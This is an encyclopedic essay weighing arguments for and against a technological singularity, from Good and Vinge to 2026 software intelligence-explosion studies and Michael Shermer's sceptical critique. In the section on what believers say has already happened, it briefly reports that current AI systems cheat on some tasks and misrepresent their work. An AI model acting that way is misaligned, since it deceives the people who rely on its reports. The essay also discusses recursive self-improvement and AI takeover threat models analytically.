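# Scientific scepticism and the technological singularity: the case for and against a runaway in machine intelligence

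## What the singularity forecast claims and what scientific scepticism asks

The technological singularity, in its best-known form, is a forecast that people will build machines that equal humans at intellectual work, and that those machines will take over designing better ones. Each generation would arrive sooner than the last, and machines would soon be the most capable minds on Earth. Some proponents expect this within years and a few believe it has started, while many scientists and engineers doubt it will happen at all. The doubters include scientific sceptics, whose movement spent decades investigating psychics, flying saucers and faith healers, and applies the same methods to such forecasts.

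### Where the word comes from

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where their known laws break down. The earliest known use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of one of the founders of electronic computing. Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

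Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, added machines to the idea of a singularity. He first used the term on a panel in 1982, and the earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He was partly describing a problem for novelists, complaining that to write an intelligible story set more than a century ahead, one had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

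Ten years later, Vinge (1993) turned it into a dated forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" can be renewed indefinitely. Vinge also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, since he thought von Neumann seemed to have in mind ordinary progress, only faster. For Vinge, the superhuman mind was essential, and without it people would merely get more technical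 riches than they could absorb.

In *The Singularity is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) brought the word to a mass readership and changed its meaning again. His singularity is a period rather than an event, in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly and people merge with their machines rather than being left behind. He bases it on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the growth rates would remain finite and would only look vertical to people without enhanced brains. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he repeated that the word is a metaphor and kept his date of about 2045.

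### Three ideas under one name

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that one advocate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected. Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the research group now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these ideas into three schools and gave each a modest claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil's school of thought is accelerating change. Its modest claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions, including AI, with fair precision.

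The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines. The modest claim is that minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop can behave like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, the argument goes, intelligence surges until it reaches a physical limit, though not necessarily along a smooth exponential.

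The last school, Vinge's, is the event horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no signal returns. Its proponents claim, at a minimum, that a future with smarter-than-human minds will differ in kind from anything in our experience. The strongest version of the claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because one would have to be as clever as a superior mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky's example was that anyone who could predict the moves of the champion chess program Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue.

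Yudkowsky observed that the modest claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. A forecaster who extends today's curve of computing power through the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the state of the world in 2099 contradicts the event horizon, the idea that no one can predict what happens after that arrival. He also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because human researchers produced the old curve, and it should no longer hold once machines do the research. An objection to "the singularity" may therefore apply to one of these ideas but not the others. If chips stopped getting cheaper, Kurzweil's dates would be much harder to defend, but an explosion driven by better software might still be possible.

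People have since used the word even more loosely. On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained this as a claim that AI can now improve itself. Elon Musk had posted much the same thing three days earlier, and in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken of "the foothills of the singularity". In *AI singularity explained*, a guide published in July by the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, Harsh Shivam noted that these men were not all making the same claim. He added that Altman had been more guarded in a 2025 essay, which described a "larval" form of self-improvement and explicitly distinguished it from an AI system rewriting its own code unaided.

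Then in October *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, a lecture by Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep pace. Clark quoted Vinge in support. But Vinge was writing about progress driven by an intelligence greater than ours, and Clark's examples (AI contributions to open problems in mathematics, to the design of viruses and drugs, and to the running of laboratory equipment) could all be sound even if no such intelligence exists. Shivam quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is not optimistic about AI, making this point: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw no reason to take the announcements seriously, since none of the executives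 had defined the term.

### The claims, taken apart

Every version of the argument uses three terms. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at almost every such task. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI does the research that produces a more capable successor, which then does the same, and so on.

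Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running a million times faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind better in kind. Speed alone might never produce the strong form. As an illustration, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of living, would reach a single human insight.

With these terms the forecast divides into six claims:

- Human-level AI is possible. Nothing about brains puts their abilities beyond the reach of a machine.
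- It will come soon, which for most advocates means within a few decades and for some within a few years.
- It will improve itself, taking over from people the research that makes AI better.
- The improvement will speed up. Each gain will make the next one come faster, and the process will not fade as the remaining problems get harder.
- The result will be superintelligence, and not just a machine somewhat abler than we are.
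- The result will be dangerous.

The claims depend on one another less than the way they are usually presented suggests. AI might become very good at AI research while remaining poor at much else, so self-improvement might begin before AI reaches human-level ability in every field. Superintelligence might also arrive without any acceleration, after a century of ordinary work by people. A full runaway, though, requires four of the claims to be true together: possibility, self-improvement, acceleration and superintelligence. Someone who thinks each of them 80 per cent likely, given that the ones before it are true, would give the runaway only a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of happening at any date.

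Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, accepts that intelligent machines are possible but rejects the predicted acceleration. He has spent much of his career trying to build machines on the principles of the brain. He has argued that a self-improving computer would run into limits on how large and fast computers can be, so it would reach the same point as other computers only a little earlier, and there would be no singularity.

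The philosopher David Chalmers accepts the mechanism but doubts the date. In *The Singularity* (2010), he defended Good's argument step by step. Replying to 26 commentaries on that article, Chalmers (2012) concluded that superintelligence would arrive "within centuries", unless something specific gets in the way. Proof that nothing of the kind could happen by 2045 would therefore refute Kurzweil's timetable but not Chalmers's conclusion, while proof that self-improvement fades would damage both.

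Whether the singularity would be dangerous is also a separate question from whether it will happen. Kurzweil expects it to put our mortality "in our own hands", and Altman called it "hugely positive". Vinge believed in it as firmly as either, but thought it could lead to the physical extinction of humanity, and that other outcomes might be even more frightening.

### Scientific scepticism

Scientific scepticism is the practice of testing claims by evidence and withholding belief until the evidence is adequate. It is more practical than scepticism in philosophy, where a sceptic doubts that we can know anything, or anything of some broad kind. Scientific sceptics trust science and ordinary observation but distrust claims that are presented as scientific without having passed scientific tests.

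Scientific scepticism as an organised movement dates from 1976, when the American philosopher Paul Kurtz founded the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal. Its early members included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the magician James Randi and the writer Martin Gardner, whose 1952 book *In the Name of Science* had surveyed cranks and pseudoscientists. The committee and its magazine, *Skeptical Inquirer*, investigated astrology, spoon-bending, ghosts and similar subjects. Magicians were as important to this work as professors, because even a physicist who is an expert on metal may not recognise sleight of hand.

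Michael Shermer, a historian of science from the next generation, founded the Skeptics Society in southern California in 1992 with the artist Pat Linse, and has edited its magazine, *Skeptic*, since then. His book *Why People Believe Weird Things* (1997) covered subjects from alien abduction to Holocaust denial. From 2001 to 2019 he wrote a monthly column in *Scientific American*, which made him probably the best-known sceptic in the United States. Shermer insists that scepticism is a method and not a position, so a sceptic puts the same questions to any belief and rules none out in advance.

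The method comes down to a few working rules, and it is easy enough to see how each bears on the singularity.

Whoever makes a claim bears the burden of proof and must supply the evidence. A sceptic can decline to believe in the singularity without showing that it will not happen. A claimant's reputation is no substitute for evidence. In the same obituary, Ulam marvelled at how well von Neumann had foreseen the political and military events of the Second World War, but also recorded that after the war his friend wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to happen almost at once.

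A claim must be testable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. Vinge did fairly well here. He named a window that closes in 2030 and described what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware performance would level off early in the 21st century because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, leaving very powerful machines that never woke up. Testing also requires definitions. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher active in the sceptical movement, heard Chalmers lecture on his argument and responded in an article on the website of IEET, a technology think tank. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI or its two more powerful successors. Marcus made the same complaint about Altman and Musk.

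David Hume argued in 1748 that belief should be proportional to the evidence, which makes belief a matter of degree. Carl Sagan's principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is related.

Investigators also have to watch for wishful thinking, beginning with their own. The physicist Richard Feynman told graduating students in 1974 that the first principle of science is not to fool yourself, and Shermer later argued in *The Believing Brain* (2011) that people usually form a belief first and find reasons for it afterwards. When Altman says of the singularity, "I've been waiting for this my whole life", or Kurzweil writes that we will live as long as we want, a sceptic becomes more careful. These hopes don't show that the forecast is wrong, since people sometimes get what they hope for. Someone who would hate to see their profession automated also has wishes that could bias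 their judgment.

Kurzweil anticipated these objections, writing that scientists learn to be sceptical and to speak cautiously, and that this habit misleads them when progress is exponential. By his account, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and could not believe that the whole genome would take only fifteen years. At a constant pace it would have taken ten thousand years, but if the yearly output doubles every year, the work is finished in the fourteenth. The example shows that a cautious forecast can be wrong when it assumes a constant pace, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence will improve exponentially.

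### Doubt and denial

That last assumption is a claim about the future, and it needs evidence as much as Kurzweil's does. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who helped found Kurtz's committee but soon left because he thought it too fond of debunking, made this point in a 1987 essay on what he called pseudo-scepticism. He wrote that a true sceptic holds that a claim has not been proved, and that anyone who holds that it has been disproved is making a claim of his own and bears the burden of proving it. If a parapsychologist reports that a subject guessed hidden cards better than chance, a critic can say that the experiment was too loose to convince him without having to prove anything, but if he says that the subject cheated, he has to show how.

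The same distinction between doubt and denial applies to the dispute over the singularity. Someone who says that nobody has given good grounds for expecting a runaway is expressing doubt, and can still give the runaway a 5 or 10 per cent chance and think it well worth studying. Hawkins goes further and denies that there would be a singularity, because computers are limited in size and speed. He may be right, but his reason needs checking like anyone else's. In particular, one would want to know how far off those limits are, since a process that stops at a physical limit could still pass a long way beyond human ability first.

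## The case for expecting a runaway

There are two main arguments for expecting a runaway. Good's design argument is about machines that build better machines, and Kurzweil's argument is based on the long history of technology. Since 2025, researchers have worked out a narrower version of the design argument that covers only AI software, and have begun to compare parts of it with data.

### Good's argument

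Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. His article is usually dated 1965, though the volume containing it came out a year later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again. Quotations often omit the condition that completes the sentence about invention, which the reading site Bookmate includes: the machine must be "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control.

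The first step is close to true by definition, because Good's definition of "ultraintelligent" includes skill at design. But the definition doesn't guarantee that anyone can build such a machine, or that the process would continue once someone had. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that Good took the repetition for granted, assuming that the first machine would create a second, the second would create a third, and so on. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because a machine that greatly improved on our designs might still leave its successor little to improve.

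Good expected the machine by 2000. He thought its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he spent much of the article on a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

### Chalmers's three premises

Good's argument takes up a few sentences, and Chalmers expanded it into one whose parts people can accept or reject separately. He distinguished three levels. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

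1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers cautiously defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

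Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could do this, or people might lose interest or ban the research because they decide a singularity would be bad. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would reduce the argument to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. If machines turn out to lack the ability to design better machines, for example, one of the premises is false, and the lack of ability is not a defeater. He conceded that some cases, such as a shortage of resources, are hard to classify.

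He offered two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Both start from empirical claims with a good deal of support in biology, but the premise's "before long" is a forecast. Evolution might also have needed a very complicated history or a great deal of luck that nobody could repeat.

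Some philosophers and scientists reject the first premise. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replied that people could then build machines that use the same processes. John Searle argued that a machine might behave just like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He took the history of failed predictions more seriously.

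Matthew Graves put the argument from the brain to sceptics in his 2017 essay *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, which appeared in *Skeptic* 22.2 beside one by Shermer. Graves argued that because human brains are not magic, people should eventually be able to build machines with the same abilities, although he acknowledged that nobody yet knew how. The premise suits the magazine's readers, because rejecting it would mean crediting the brain with something beyond physics, the kind of claim they are used to distrusting. It supports the possibility of human-level AI, but not any particular view of when it will come or how fast it would improve afterwards.

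Chalmers's second premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI. He called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but he pointed out that it is not obviously extendible, because getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy of a person is no more intelligent than the person. With machine learning, however, researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. Someone could still deny it by claiming that human intelligence is at or near a limit, but it would be a strange coincidence if the limit were exactly where evolution has got to.

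### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's argument written as a mathematical induction. Call the first machine above human level AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the ratio between their levels of intelligence. Chalmers claimed that every machine in the series will create a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio. If so, the series must eventually reach superintelligence.

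Most of the argument is definition and logic. The exception is what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He described it as the argument's most crucial assumption and thought an opponent would do best to attack it. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even an infinite number of generations would then add only about 21 per cent in total.

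Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundred generations would multiply the starting level by nearly 14,000. Whether any real type of system behaves like this is an empirical question, and the argument depends on it more than on anything else.

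The argument also depends on what "10 per cent more intelligent" means. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling adds one point, a series that explodes on the original scale may climb at a steady pace. Chalmers answered that the measure has to match our ordinary sense of what far greater intelligence would be. He also gave a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity, an ability whose growth brings at least a proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might be one. If programming skill exploded, other abilities that go along with it would explode too. He thought this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

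Chalmers raised only the possibility that such a process could begin below the human level, because in 2010 there was no clear example of a machine that could start it. This idea has since become central to the argument.

To explain why a runaway would be fast, believers add an idea that Chalmers called the speed explosion and traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In Yudkowsky's version from 1996, computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once human-level machines are doing that work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), by which time the speed would be infinite. Growth with a shrinking doubling time is called hyperbolic. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, as Chalmers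 acknowledged, but he thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits, so the process could go a very long way before it stopped.

A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, as in Vinge's example of a dog with a thousand years to think, or they could become more intelligent slowly. Together, the two explosions would produce the sudden and extreme change that most people associate with the singularity.

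### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks the process has been running since life began, so his argument doesn't require an ultraintelligent designer to start it. He sees biological evolution and then technology as one long development in which each stage provides the tools for the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In his view, more powerful tools make the next stage arrive sooner.

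A single technology improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Kurzweil claims that another technology takes over before this slowdown holds back overall progress. He listed five such technologies in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The amount of computing that a dollar buys kept growing exponentially across all five, and he expects a sixth to continue that growth when integrated circuits reach their limits.

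Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years. On that basis, he wrote, the 21st century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One can get this figure by counting each decade at its final rate. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460.

Kurzweil needed further assumptions to get from the general law to a date for AI. Chalmers noted that Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level AI by about 2030 relied on an estimate of when people would be able to emulate a whole brain, and he had the impression that most neuroscientists found such estimates too optimistic. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought AI was held back more by a lack of the right algorithms than by slow hardware.

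Unlike Good's argument, Kurzweil's law doesn't imply that the doubling time shrinks once machines take over the design work. Kurzweil could therefore be right about superintelligence even if a runaway, in the strict sense, never happens.

### The software argument

The current version of the design argument assumes no increase in hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed the same. They concluded that better software alone could plausibly make AI progress accelerate. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can use an improved AI system to develop its successor almost immediately.

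Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the fullest recent statement of the case, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and consider it possible but far from certain.

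Their argument starts from the number of researchers that AI could match, whereas Good's started from a single exceptionally intelligent machine. OpenAI's computers can produce around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily output by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that today's leading companies employ.

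This estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than present systems, which may be false. Also, 20 million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, since many would duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same experiments. But the argument can still hold if the gain is much smaller. Chan and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the reverse, in which there are ten times fewer researchers than today or they work ten times slower, and think that progress would then slow dramatically.

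The second half of the argument is a feedback loop in which this workforce produces better AI, which makes the workforce larger or more able. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide margins of error.

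They then used averages of those figures to estimate how fast software would improve once AI does all the research. Software quality would first double in about four and a half months, and each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today. Yudkowsky's 1996 series has the same shape, except that its intervals halve each time. Both series reach infinity in a finite time, this one after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say that this cannot happen, because some problems have to be solved one after another and hardware can only run so fast.

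The crucial step is easier to check than it was in 2010, because r can be estimated from past research. But the proportionality thesis is still an assumption. To apply the calculation to systems that become more capable, not just cheaper to run, Chan and colleagues had to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in direct proportion to the gain in capability. They call this assumption "potentially questionable". It could be wrong in either direction, and they point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

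They also list four things that could hold the process back: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They judge that none of these clearly prevents an explosion, but admit that the evidence on computing power is mixed and that there is no direct evidence on slow processes.

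The data problem bears on Chalmers's second premise, because people may struggle to provide useful examples for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this by having models attempt problems, check the results and learn from the successes. This method may also suit AI research, since an AI system can test a change and see whether it helps. It suits biology less well, because the feedback comes from slow, expensive experiments. An explosion might then begin in software and leave other fields some way behind, much as Chalmers's version with a self-amplifying capacity allows.

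### What believers say has already happened

Chan and colleagues report that AI already writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, and that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. An automated research pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But current systems cheat on some tasks and misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. They conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. They think newer systems are probably getting close.

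Clark endorsed that conclusion shortly before he told the IMF that the singularity had begun. The two statements are compatible only because he defined the singularity much more loosely in his lecture.

Some observers don't see even the beginnings of Good's loop in these developments. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, records their view that AI tools in a process run by people are more like the spreadsheet that replaced paper, or the programming languages that replaced machine code. Those inventions also helped engineers to build better computers, and no runaway followed. Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops, with better chips running better tools for chip design, but they think AI differs in how much of the work it could take over. A spreadsheet leaves nearly all of the research to people, who don't get any faster,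 whereas an AI system speeds up more of the process as it takes over more of the tasks. The comparison with spreadsheets therefore holds as long as people still have to do a substantial part of the work, but it would no longer hold under full automation.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a bolder claim about the present in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. Chan and colleagues, writing in the same month, described the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. Both descriptions could be accurate if the change was very recent, but a few months is a short time in which to identify a trend.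 Amodei is well placed to see what is happening inside a leading company, but he also has an interest in people believing that its products are extraordinarily powerful, and he acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype. However, he was using the claim to argue that companies, including his own, should slow down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to a hostile blog post, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei meant a model that builds its successor with no human involvement, and he wrote that today's AI cannot do this but may be able to in the near future. By Amodei's account, partial self-improvement exists but the form that Good described does not. His proposal would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier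 model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait in the meantime.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the AI race stopped altogether, found a delay of fourteen days per generation almost laughably short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed, as an optimistic case, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the level he fears. The delays would then add up to twelve weeks.

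A legal limit on the speed of AI research would count as active prevention, one of Chalmers's defeaters. If governments imposed a strict limit and no runaway followed, we would learn little about whether the argument was sound. It would be a better test of the third premise if AI better than any human researcher took over the research, nobody held it back, and progress still failed to speed up.

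## Michael Shermer's case against

Shermer writes about machine intelligence for general readers, often in a single magazine page. He treats the singularity like any other prophecy, asking who makes it, how similar prophecies have fared and how much would have to go right for it to come true. He does not start from Chalmers's premises or from the returns to research. Some of his arguments count against a runaway, but more of them count only against the fear that a runaway would destroy us, and he seldom separates the two.

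### From "centuries away" to protopia

In October 2011 Shermer spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York, where hundreds of believers had gathered to hear about progress towards Kurzweil's date of 2045. He had to give his talk early because wireless interference stopped a roboticist's swarm of small robots from working. He described the meeting in *In the Year 9595*, his *Scientific American* column for January 2012. He also recalled another recent conference, where he had asked David Ferrucci, whose team at IBM built the quiz-playing computer Watson, whether Watson knew that it had beaten the *Jeopardy!* champions. Ferrucci said that it did, "Because I told it that it won." Shermer took the joke as a sign of how far computers were from self-awareness. He concluded that the singularity was ten years away and always would be, and that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence.

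By 2017 Shermer was answering a different claim, that superintelligence was a danger. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all warned about it, partly under the influence of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Shermer replied in March with another *Scientific American* column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, printed as "Apocalypse AI". He also wrote a longer article for *Skeptic*, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, in which he said he would focus on fears about "runaway" AI and called them a version of the old myth about people who play God with their technologies.

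Shermer makes his case most fully in *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, which *Skeptic* published in July 2024. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "protopia" for a world that gets slightly better every year. Shermer thinks most AI scientists work towards this, and that neither Kurzweil's paradise nor the extinction Yudkowsky fears is likely. He gives seven reasons to doubt that AI threatens our existence. Five of them concern the motives of machines or the competence of their designers, and would not count against a runaway even if they were all correct. The two that would are that technology advances by small steps, so people would have time to see trouble coming, and that history has produced nothing like the predicted paradise or extinction.

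The phrase "centuries away" does not appear in the 2024 article. Shermer had moved from saying that human-level AI was too remote to worry about to saying that it would probably be harmless. His original claim was a forecast, so by Truzzi's rule it needed evidence of its own.

### Prophets who expect to be there

In the 2012 column, Shermer wrote that his "baloney-detection alarm" goes off when a soothsayer predicts that the biggest event in human history will happen in the soothsayer's own lifetime. He wanted to hear a futurist, for once, choose the year 2525 or 7510. He suspected that nobody does because a distant date offers no hope to anyone now alive.

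Part of this argument concerns motive, which is a good reason to check a forecaster's reasoning more carefully but cannot show that the reasoning is bad. One can test whether forecasters really do choose dates within their own lifetimes. Chalmers had published his argument two years earlier with a deadline of "within centuries", which is close to what Shermer said he wanted to hear. Some people also do live to see what they predicted. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the first atomic bombs exploded twelve years later.

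The other part of Shermer's argument is about probability. He appeals to the Copernican principle, the rule in astronomy that the Earth has no privileged position in the universe, which he takes to mean that we are not special. If our generation is ordinary, the greatest event in history is unlikely to happen in our time.

How unlikely this is depends on whether one counts years or people. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, so a lifetime of 80 years is about one part in 3,750 of its history. But for most of that history there were very few people. Demographers roughly estimate that over 100 billion people have ever been born, and about 8 billion of them, or one in fourteen, are alive today. The number of people is surely the better measure for an event that depends on human invention, since periods with few people produce few inventions. The share alive today would be higher still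 if one counted only people with the education and equipment to do research.

The choice greatly affects how much evidence a believer needs. If the forecast starts with a one-in-fourteen chance of being true, evidence that is thirteen times more likely to appear if it is true than if it is false would raise this to an even chance. Starting from one in 3,750, the evidence would have to be nearly 3,750 times more likely. So the Copernican principle gives a reason for doubt, but on the more sensible count it is a mild one that ordinary evidence could outweigh.

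The principle also gives no reason to favour the year 2525. If the event ever happens, the generation alive at the time will have had the same reason as ours to think it wouldn't happen in their lifetime.

### The roundworm

Shermer relied on the neuroscientist Christof Koch for his claim that human-level AI was centuries away. Biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but Koch said that they were clueless about how the worm "thinks". A human mind is billions of times more complex. Shermer reasoned that if we cannot explain the worm, we are a very long way from explaining ourselves, and so from reproducing a mind in a computer. He added that we do not know how brains produce consciousness, a separate objection that applies to much more than the singularity.

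This is a serious difficulty for anyone planning to build AI by copying or understanding the brain. Good expected his designers to do that, and Kurzweil's timetable relied on scanning and simulating the brain. But even if we cannot explain intelligence, we might still build it using systems that learn. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of brains. The writer Robert Wright made this comparison on Shermer's own podcast in August 2026. According to the summary of the episode, *Are We Building a God?*, he argued that deep learning resembles evolution because neural networks find solutions for themselves and sometimes recreate functions that natural selection built into the brain.

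Even if the argument from the roundworm is sound, it supports only the conclusion that human-level AI will arrive later. It gives no reason to expect that such AI would then improve slowly.

### Small steps

Shermer's favourite example of progress is the car. Since the 1950s manufacturers have added headrests, air bags, anti-lock brakes, satellite navigation and lane warnings, and are now approaching full self-driving. No single change was a revolution, and he says most technologies, "including and especially AI", develop this way.

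Shermer took the idea of protopia from Kelly, but one of the stories he repeats from Kelly supports it poorly. Kelly found in old magazines that people had expected the World Wide Web to be better television. They missed what mattered about it, that users would create most of the content. Kelly expects the Web's future to differ from the Web as much as the Web did from television. In this story, a long series of small technical improvements led to something hardly anyone had foreseen.

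Shermer's argument also has a logical gap, because the size of a step does not show how soon the next one will follow. A machine that improves by 1 per cent at each step doubles its performance in about 70 years if the steps are yearly, and in about 70 weeks if they are weekly. Chalmers's explosion consists entirely of modest steps. To argue against a runaway, Shermer would need to show that the steps will keep coming at roughly the usual intervals.

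Émile Torres, who writes about threats to human survival, replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to the longer 2017 article. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) argues that the record of most technologies is irrelevant here, because AIs, unlike cars, can create better versions of themselves. A program whose main goal was to design more intelligent programs could start the kind of loop that Good described.

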